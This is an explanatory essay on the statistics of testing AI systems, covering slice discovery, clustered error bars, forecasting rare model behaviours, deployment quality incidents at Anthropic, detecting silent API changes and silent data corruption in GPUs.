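Choosing tests better than at random is unlikely to cut the number needed to find a failure by much more than half. If a block of failing inputs fills a thousandth of the input space and could be anywhere, each test rules out at most a thousandth of the block's possible positions. Even if no two tests ruled out the same positions, the first failure could come anywhere from the first test to the thousandth, so finding it would take about 500 tests on average, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

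The method also has a cost that the number of tests doesn't show. Comparing ten candidates with every earlier test takes about 5n² distance calculations over n tests. If adaptive testing achieves its best possible saving, the costs are:

| Failure rate | Random tests needed | Adaptive tests needed | Distance calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1.25 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
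| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 1.25 trillion |

In the first row, each test saved costs 2,500 distance calculations. In the last, it costs 2.5 million.

In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted faults and found adaptive random testing highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On a well-known triangle-classification program, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while adaptive testing took prohibitively long. They also argued that earlier studies had used unreasonably high failure rates, which make the adaptive method look more efficient than it is. With a small, fixed number of tests, the adaptive method was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure.

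Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied that he would disbelieve any conclusion about testing that came from artificial faults, because programmers' real mistakes are different. This objection also applies to Chen and colleagues' gains, which came from planted faults. The amount of computation has been a longer-lasting problem. *Adaptive Random Testing with Qgrams the Illusion Comes True* (2025) still starts from the quadratic number of distance calculations, and says that variants designed to reduce it often detect fewer faults.

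The time spent calculating distances matters less when each test is slow. If a language model takes five seconds to answer a prompt and a distance calculation takes a microsecond, 2.5 million calculations take half as long as the test they avoid. For language models, it is harder to tell whether the distance between two prompts is related to whether the model fails on them.

### A bad slice inside a 99% score

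A slice of a model's inputs can play the same role as a block of failing inputs in a program. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions drawn at random from its traffic, and it gets 99% of them right. Unknown to the company, the chatbot fails on 60% of questions that involve adding up hours across midnight, which make up 0.5% of the traffic. The sample should look like this:

| | Questions across midnight | All other questions |
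|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Failure rate | 60% | 0.7% |
| Expected number in the sample | 5 | 995 |
| Expected errors | 3 | 7 |

The sample almost certainly includes questions from the slice, since the chance that it contains none is 0.995^1,000, or 0.7%. The chance that it contains no error from the slice is about 5%, so the company has probably seen the failures. But a reviewer who reads the ten errors finds one about a night shift, one about a flight and one about a slow-cooked joint of meat, mixed with seven unrelated mistakes. The two questions from the slice that the chatbot answered correctly are among the other 990.

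If the company had already labelled these questions, the pattern would be obvious. If a label covers five of the 1,000 questions and is unrelated to the errors, the chance that it includes three or more of the ten errors is only about seven in a million. But an analyst who searches a million such labels would expect to find about seven that do so by chance.

If the company tested 50 questions from the slice, the model would answer about 30 incorrectly, which would put the slice's failure rate between roughly 45% and 74% with 95% confidence. Fifty ordinary questions would probably produce no errors. To get 50 slice questions by random sampling, the company would need to test about 10,000. Sampling the slice separately is called stratified sampling, and it requires someone to identify the slice first.

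The overall score is also a poor way to check a repair, because making the slice as accurate as the other questions would raise overall accuracy only from 99% to 99.3%. A slice ten times rarer, with 0.05% of traffic, would be absent from 61% of samples of 1,000.

### Error bars for grouped questions

The company's questions were a simple random sample, so the ordinary margin of error on its 99% result is valid even though the errors concentrate in one slice. Many public test sets instead contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for these test sets.

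A standard error measures how much a score would vary if the tester repeated the test with new questions. The ordinary version is SE = s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores on n questions. The clustered version adds a term for questions in the same group:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If questions in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

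Take six questions, two on each of three passages, and a model that gets both questions right on two passages and both wrong on the third. The average is 0.67 and the ordinary standard error is 0.21. The products add up to 1.33, which divided by 36 is 0.037, and the clustered standard error is √(0.044 + 0.037), or 0.29. (Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for 300.)

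Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which in turn gives the effective sample size in the last column:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H, reading | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
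| MGSM, maths in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

On DROP, the true standard error is about three times what the ordinary formula gives, so a two-point lead that looks decisive could easily be due to chance. MGSM asks each maths problem in ten languages, and the ratio of its clustered standard error to the ordinary one implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, far higher than designers of surveys and trials typically assume.

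A model's repeated answers to the same question also form a group. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. Asking an unlimited number of times cuts it by only two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

The clustered formula assumes that the tester drew the groups independently and knows which group each question belongs to. It can't correct for groups that nobody has recorded, such as prompts that different employees copied from the same web page.

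Another problem with tests of single slices is that they are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars can be far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The usual method treats the average score as normally distributed, which is a good approximation only for large samples. If a model gets 49 of 50 questions right, this method gives a 95% interval from 94% to 102%, although a score above 100% is impossible. An exact binomial interval runs from about 89% to 99.9%, so the lower limit of 94% was also too optimistic. Bowyer and colleagues recommend methods of this kind and Bayesian ones, and say that both are easy to use. The choice of method matters less for a slice with 30 failures in 50 questions, because the normal approximation is much better when the score is near 50%.

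### Finding slices that nobody has named

Slice discovery is an attempt to find the company's problem with midnight without someone guessing it first. Methods differ, but a typical one has four steps:

1. Convert each test input into an embedding, a long list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar inputs similar numbers.
2. Group the inputs that the model got wrong, or look for groups with unusually high error rates.
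3. Describe what the members of each group have in common, usually with the help of a language model.
4. Collect new inputs that fit the description and check whether the model fails on those too.

The fourth step is necessary because the search picks groups for their high error rates, and some of those rates will be high by chance rather than because the inputs are difficult.

Much of this work began with images, where the problem was called hidden stratification. A classifier does well on average but badly on a subgroup that its labels don't distinguish. For example, a model could learn to recognise a collapsed lung on an X-ray by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, and so miss the condition in untreated patients. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods searched the labels already attached to the data, which fails when the relevant label is missing. Domino (Eyuboglu et al.,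 2022) instead grouped errors in an embedding space and chose a description for each group from a prepared list of phrases. *HiBug2* (2025) classes it as a method that forms groups first and describes them afterwards. Newer methods often label every image with many attributes first, then search combinations of them. This makes the groups easier to understand, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as attributes are added.

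Researchers usually score these image methods by planting a known slice and counting how many of a method's ten highest-ranked inputs belong to it. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that they prefer this to measuring how much of the slice a method recovers, because recovery depends on how they match reported slices to real ones. But the score excludes reported slices that match no real one, so it doesn't measure false discoveries.

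*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for weaknesses in language models by using a model to name the skill that each test question requires, then grouping similar skills into a tree that runs from broad subjects to narrow ones. On a mathematics test, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that need trigonometry. To check whether the method could find known weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues planted ten in artificial test results. EvalTree usually beat the best results of two older methods on a score that rewards finding the affected questions and penalises flagging others.

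EvalTree tests each group of questions for low accuracy but doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests. If 200 groups all had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, a 5% test could flag about ten by chance. Users can choose a stricter threshold, but the method doesn't specify how strict it needs to be. Training a model on data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found raised the model's mathematics accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics data, which is some indirect evidence that those weaknesses are real.

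People can also help define a suspected slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise slices of online comments, using human labels for the comments it was least sure about. For comments marked "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, 2% of those available. Other versions reached 81% to 83% with 1,000 to 3,500 labels. Slices with shared vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, needed fewer labels than slices defined by readers' reactions.

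Those accuracies are hard to judge without knowing what share of the comments belongs to the slice. If it were one in five, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. The 85.8% is also the best result from several configurations, and picking the best result tends to overstate accuracy.

### How many discovered slices are real

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how often a search reports patterns that don't exist and misses ones that do. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. Using about half of the test items, it calculates the gap between the model's error rates on items with and without each property. It then creates decoy properties by shuffling the yes and no labels among the items, and recalculates the gaps to estimate how large a gap chance can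 produce.

For example, if six of ten real properties have a gap of at least 25 points, and so do 12 of 200 decoys, then chance would produce about 10 × 12/200 = 0.6 such properties. That is 10% of the six, which is the most that JANUS allows. JANUS then checks the six on the other half of the test items, where each gap must have the same direction as before and be at least 10 points.

In a controlled test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions by looking up codes in linked tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when the final step needed three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it needed one. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties, but five of those six involved the same long chain of lookups, so the six were not all separate weaknesses.

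JANUS confirmed no high-error groups in samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine, an older search method, found groups with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench v2. The model's overall error rates were 44% and 51%, respectively, so the MuSiQue groups were not far above average. First results can also be very misleading, as in a separate analysis of LongBench v2 where one property had a gap of 36 points on the first half of the data but only 5 on the second.

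Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the model's errors among the questions, so that any pattern left was false, and repeated this 50,000 times. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once:

| Test | JANUS reports a pattern before the second half | JANUS confirms a pattern | Benjamini–Hochberg confirms a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
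| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

Checking on fresh data removed most of the false patterns. The standard procedure did better than JANUS on this measure. At the same 10% setting, it also found the same six patterns in the controlled test, so the decoys did not improve the results here. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 for LongBench v2 cut JANUS's false confirmations to 3.7%.

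JANUS also missed most real patterns of moderate size. When Repantis and colleagues simulated one property that raised the error rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the pattern between 0.4% and 9.7% of the time. For JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time, the increase had to be about 36 points for the first two tests and 46 for LongBench v2. The clean benchmark results are therefore weak evidence against moderate weaknesses.

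The chatbot's slice has a gap of 59 points, but splitting its five questions between the two halves would leave only two or three in each, too few for a reliable comparison. JANUS excludes very small groups for this reason. This kind of search can propose a large slice from a random sample, but for a rare slice the company needs many more questions or an error-rich source such as user complaints.

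The check on fresh data also requires the two halves to contain separate groups, such as different documents. If questions about one document are split between the halves, a problem with that document can produce the same false pattern twice. A tester can reduce this risk by assigning whole documents, rather than single questions, to one half or the other. Repantis and colleagues say their experiments don't establish control of false reports when observations are clustered.

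### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A failure that happens once in a million answers can still matter, because popular models answer far more than a million questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Even if a thousand queries all produce harmless answers, their elicitation probabilities can differ measurably.

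Their method applies the extreme value theory that engineers use for the deepest corrosion pit, with queries in place of patches of metal. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

−ln(−ln p)

If the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

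Say that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the single worst has one of one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives:

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
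| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Many low probabilities can also add up to a high chance that at least one query produces the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using four models from Anthropic. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

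The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in three-quarters of cases.

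The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who used one prompt to generate 100,000 queries for each substance and divided them into test and deployment sets. They didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

A rare slice of queries can make the forecast wrong even if test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a slice that nearly always triggers the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries misses the slice 90% of the time. When that happens, the ten highest scores all come from other queries, and the line fitted to them doesn't account for the roughly ten queries in a deployment of 100,000 that will trigger the behaviour.

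Measuring the elicitation probabilities can take thousands of answers per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number by a factor of 10 to 20 by sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an answer that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write counts as a hundredth of an answer. This method doesn't help with slices that the test leaves out.

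### Whether distance between inputs means anything

Corrosion inspectors can use distance because neighbouring spots on a pipe tend to corrode alike. Adaptive random testing and slice discovery similarly depend on nearby inputs tending to succeed or fail alike.

Even for a simple program, the ordinary distance between two inputs is only a rough guide to whether both will fail. In Chen and colleagues' example, the inputs (3.5, 0) and (0, 3.5) are 4.9 units apart and both fail, while (2, 1.9) fails and (2, 2.1), 0.2 units away, does not. Failure depends on the sum of the two numbers, so the difference between sums is a better measure of distance, but a tester would have to know about the fault to choose it.

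For language models, the tester has to choose an embedding, usually from an existing network. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) does this for images, using a network called CLIP. Such a network may place two inputs close together for reasons that don't affect the model under test. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that embeddings of prompts tend to group them by topic and mix different kinds of error. A chatbot's mistakes about night shifts and flights would probably end up in separate groups, although they have the same cause. Inputs that are close together can also behave very differently. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a query can change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

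Huang and colleagues address this by writing a description of each error and embedding it together with the prompt. This should bring the night-shift and flight prompts closer together, but it works only for prompts the model has already failed on. An untried prompt has no error to describe, so the improved distance can't predict whether the model will fail on it. The distance helps sort known failures into kinds, whereas a pipe inspector uses distance to estimate the pipe's condition between readings.

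Covering an input space evenly also becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with ten positions in each direction covers a tank floor with 100 readings. A 20-dimensional grid with only two positions in each direction needs about a million tests, and embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more. Even if 1,000 prompts are spread as far apart as possible, nearly all of the embedding space is still far from any test.

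Distance is more useful once a tester has found a failure. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a search that takes paragraphs on which a model has made mistakes and looks for similar ones to test next. ProbeLLM splits its tests between new topics and small variations on questions that the model got wrong. Both resemble adaptive cluster sampling, but Thompson could correct for the extra damaged squares because he knew how each square had entered the sample. When a language model invents the next question, nobody knows how likely that question was to appear. In ProbeLLM's search starting from a general-knowledge test, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 38% of the questions and Grok 4.1 Fast on 47%. These rates apply only to the questions in that search and can't serve as estimates of how often either model fails in use.

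A tester can check whether a distance measure is useful by imitating the corrosion inspector. The tester picks prompts at several distances from each failure in a random sample, ignoring whether they seem likely to fail, and runs them all. If 20% of the nearest prompts fail, 5% of those a little farther away and 1% of the rest, the measure helps predict failures over a short range, and the tester knows roughly how far to search. If prompts near a failure fail no more often than others, there is no reason to use that measure to spread tests apart, and random prompts are easier to choose.

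## Quality loss in deployed AI services that affects some users, servers or periods

A model can answer a prompt well in testing but poorly in use, because a deployed service includes much more than the model. Routing software sends each request to one of many servers, other programs turn the model's calculations into text, and engineers keep changing all of it. A fault in one of these parts often worsens the answers to only some requests.

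### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the service that runs its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, the service began misrouting about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read very long texts. These servers gave worse answers to the misrouted requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across the servers, sent more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

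By then two more faults had appeared. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips, and the model occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug could exclude the most probable word, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

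Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic says it had trouble distinguishing these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It removed the faulty setting on 2 September and began deploying a routing fix on 4 September, which reached the last platform on 18 September.

Misrouting was much more common on some cloud platforms than on others. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google's. A customer who tested the model through Google would almost certainly not have seen the fault.

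Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the same user's follow-up requests. Suppose that 0.8% of requests go wrong and each user sends 50. If the software routed every request independently, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer, usually just one. With perfectly sticky routing, 0.8% of users would get 50 bad answers each and everyone else would get none. A reviewer who read all 5,000 requests from 100 randomly chosen users would then miss the fault 45% of the time, the same as a reviewer who read only one request from each user.

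The actual routing was somewhere in between. Anthropic says about 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and that some users fared much worse than others. This helps explain why the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

### Three changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The company says the changes did not affect the API, which other companies' programs use to access the models.

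| Change | In effect | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, unless the user chose another setting |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

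Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was in effect between 10 and 16 April. A user who often left sessions idle could therefore have seen the tool get worse twice, recover in two steps, and then get worse again. Another user who chose the longer reasoning setting and never left a session idle for an hour would have noticed only the last change. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

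The company gives a reason for each change. It lowered the default because some users waited so long that the screen seemed frozen, and later called that change "the wrong tradeoff". It meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, the program kept deleting reasoning at every turn. The company added the instruction because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length.

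Outsiders can check only part of this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that the company deleted the reasoning mainly to save itself money, and a user who said that the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic announced its removal. It also describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions that Claude Code takes, such as editing a file. She found that the model had shifted from reading code first to editing first, and that it reasoned less deeply. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the number of calls suggests. Each session has about 34 calls on average, and these are far from independent because they share a task and settings.

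### Failures of sampling and failures of measurement

A test can miss a fault because it includes no affected requests, or because it includes some and scores them as good. Let s be the share of tested requests that the fault affects, and m the chance that the test reveals the fault in an affected request. If tests are independent, the chance that n of them reveal nothing is

(1 − s × m)^n

If 0.8% of test requests reach a degraded server (s = 0.8%) and the scoring detects the problem in 10% of those (m = 10%), a test of 1,000 requests has a 45% chance of missing it. A test that runs only on healthy servers (s = 0) will miss the problem however good the scoring is, and adding requests won't help if the scoring can't distinguish a degraded answer from a good one (m = 0).

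The 2025 routing fault seems to have involved both problems. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, to catch errors like the misrouting, which suggests its earlier tests didn't cover those systems well enough. It also says the tests were too noisy, and that they missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

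Stray Thai characters are much easier to measure, because a simple program can search for them and normal answers to English questions rarely contain them. If they appeared in one answer in 10,000, a scan of 30,000 answers would find at least one 95% of the time. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after the incident. The compiler bug was harder to measure, since it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

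In 2026, tests missed the bug that deleted reasoning mainly because they rarely sampled the conditions that triggered it. A tester had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it, which few tests do. An unrelated display change also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

The instruction to be brief was different, because every test of the new version included it. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality, but the tests evidently lacked the tasks that it harmed. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how large they were. If it ran 20 and the instruction did no harm, there is a 64% chance that at least one would show a significant change at the 5% level. Chance is a less likely explanation because both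 models dropped, but they presumably answered the same questions, so the two results are not fully independent.

Internal tests showed that the lower reasoning default slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter, so this was not a detection failure. Anthropic decided that the trade-off was worthwhile, but many users disagreed.

### Comparing servers with each other

A company's overall success rate is a poor way to find a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a healthy service succeeds on 80% of requests and the fault lowers this to 70% on the affected servers. (Anthropic has not published the real size of the loss.) If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.08 percentage points, to 79.92%.

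The number of independent requests needed in each arm of a comparison is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Comparison | Success rates | Requests per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, 0.8% affected | 80% and 79.92% | 3.9 million |
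| All traffic before and after, 16% affected | 80% and 78.4% | 10,100 |
| Healthy servers and affected servers | 80% and 70% | 290 |

Comparing the servers directly takes less than a ten-thousandth as many requests, because the difference is 125 times larger and the formula squares it.

The engineer usually doesn't know which servers are affected, but searching for them still takes fairly few requests. Suppose there are 125 groups of servers, each handling 0.8% of traffic, and the engineer compares each group with all the others. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%, each comparison must use a significance level of 0.04%. About 400 requests per group are then enough, or 50,000 in total, compared with nearly eight million for the two arms of the overall comparison.

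The comparison is fair only if the groups receive similar requests. Servers for long documents will have a different success rate from servers for short questions, even when both are working properly. The engineer can avoid this problem by sending the same test questions to every group. If the comparison uses real requests, several from one user provide less evidence than the same number from different users, because sticky routing sends each user's requests to the same server.

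The labels also have to be related to the cause. If a bug depends on batch size and every server handles all batch sizes, comparing servers won't reveal it. Comparing answers by batch size would, but only if the company recorded the batch size for each request. Slice discovery can propose other groupings, but only from recorded data.

### Detecting changes from outside

A customer usually can't tell which server answered a request, and the provider may change the model without saying so. Running a large set of test questions every hour would reveal some changes, but it is expensive. One attempt to test five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

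*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much cheaper method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The customer sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the reported logarithms. These vary slightly from one request to the next, partly because the chip processes each request along with other people's, so the customer averages them over several replies.

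Suppose two tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 one day, and −0.62 and −1.05 the next. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.15, so their average is 0.135. Shuffling the replies between the two days many times shows how often chance would produce an average difference that large.

In controlled tests on five small models, Chauvin and colleagues made changes of many sizes, from one step of extra training to deleting most of the model's weights. They calculated how often each detection method gave a higher score to a comparison of the original with a changed model than to a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would achieve 50%. Log probability tracking achieved 91.5% and a test of 100 algebra questions achieved 87.8%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

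They then monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody confirmed any of them. Two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above each service's usual level, so they may have missed many smaller changes. Two of the 37 changes appeared in both the free and paid versions of a model, so not all 37 were separate events.

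If changes occurred steadily at the study's average rate of 0.86 detected changes per service per year, a service would have a 19% chance of changing within 90 days of a test. At one provider, Fireworks, the rate was 2.2 a year, which gives a 42% chance. These figures assume that changes are independent, although a provider may well update many services together.

Log probability tracking would probably have missed a fault like Anthropic's misrouting in its early weeks. The method compares one day's 24 replies with the next day's. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, all 24 replies come from healthy servers 82% of the time, and a single odd reply shifts the day's average by only 1/24 of its difference from a normal reply. Checking for individual replies that differ greatly from the rest can also help customers find partial faults.

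### Inputs where the answer is nearly tied

Most services don't report log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the text of the reply. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are nearly tied for first place. Many services let the customer set a temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses. If the top token leads by a score difference of d at temperature T, and other tokens are negligible, the model picks it with probability

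1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Now suppose a small change to the model increases d by 0.01:

| Lead of the top token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.01 | from 50% to 50.2% | from 50% to 99.995% |
| From 2 to 2.01 | from 88.1% to 88.2% | practically 100% both times |

At a low temperature, the change doesn't affect the output for a prompt that has one clearly most likely reply. When two replies are almost equally likely, the model gives either one before the change but only one of them afterward.

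To find border inputs, the customer sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get different replies. A prompt with an exact tie gets three identical replies a quarter of the time, so this method finds three-quarters of such prompts. The customer then sends five of the prompts it kept, three times each, at regular intervals. If all five still have exact ties and the replies are independent, the chance that every prompt gets three identical replies is about one in 1,000.

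Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive services daily for 23 days and flagged eight changes. One provider confirmed one of these changes in a public notice, acknowledging that it had begun sending requests for one model to a different model. This is better confirmation than the earlier study had, but it covers only one change. The researchers counted a change only if the old and new states each lasted at least four days, so they would not have counted a fault that lasted only an afternoon.

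Neither method shows whether a change made the answers better, worse or just different. A new chip or a harmless software update can trigger an alarm, so the methods are most useful for deciding when to run a larger quality test. They also can't detect changes in a product built on an unchanged API, such as the three that affected Claude Code in 2026.

### Chips that silently give wrong answers

Some faults are in the hardware, including the silent data corruption described earlier. Meta (2025) puts the current rate at about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a random test of 300 chips would find no faulty chips 74% of the time, but a training job on 10,000 chips would include about ten. Operators therefore have to check every chip, and a chip that passes once may still be faulty.

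Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training jobs at ByteDance over 35 million GPU-hours. They detected 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs, or one for every 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure in training. At that overall rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google has reported one every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*.

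All the incidents at ByteDance recurred on the same devices, so these were permanent faults rather than one-off errors that could happen to any chip. The researchers' counting method may have favoured this result slightly, because it included warnings from one type of check only if they came from GPUs that the system flagged repeatedly and later confirmed as faulty, which would leave out one-off errors. But the researchers also reproduced the faults directly, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as engineers removed the bad GPUs.

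Their system, Aegis, relies partly on checksums. To multiply two tables of numbers, A and B, a chip fills in a third table, C. The chip can also calculate the sum of each row of C by adding up each row of B and multiplying A by those sums. The two results should match. If a row of C should be 19 and 22, the second method gives 41, so a chip that returns 19 and 23, which add up to 42, fails the check. AI training uses numbers with so few digits that rounding can also cause a mismatch. Aegis therefore adds them up with more digits, and repeats any suspicious calculation to see whether the result changes. It also compares results that training already computes twice.

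To limit the slowdown to 0.86%, Aegis applies the checksums to only a sample of calculations. This works because the faults are concentrated. If it checked one calculation in ten, it would catch an isolated error 10% of the time, but it would catch at least one of 30 errors from the same GPU 96% of the time.

Tests before training are less reliable. In a separate trial on eight faulty machines, the manufacturer's tests caught two, while Aegis caught all eight using ten training runs on each machine. The eight had already passed strict screening, so they were unusually hard to catch, and Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for such tests elsewhere. One GPU gave a different training result in one of 50 identical runs. If its true failure rate was 2%, ten runs would miss the fault 82% of the time.

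Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 faulty GPUs, also at ByteDance, so the two studies are not entirely independent. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and about 40% appeared around a year later. Some GPUs made errors only in certain types of calculation or with certain ranges of numbers. When engineers replayed the workload that had exposed a fault, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. To be 95% confident that a GPU's failure rate was below one in 100 million, an engineer would need about 300 million replays without an error.

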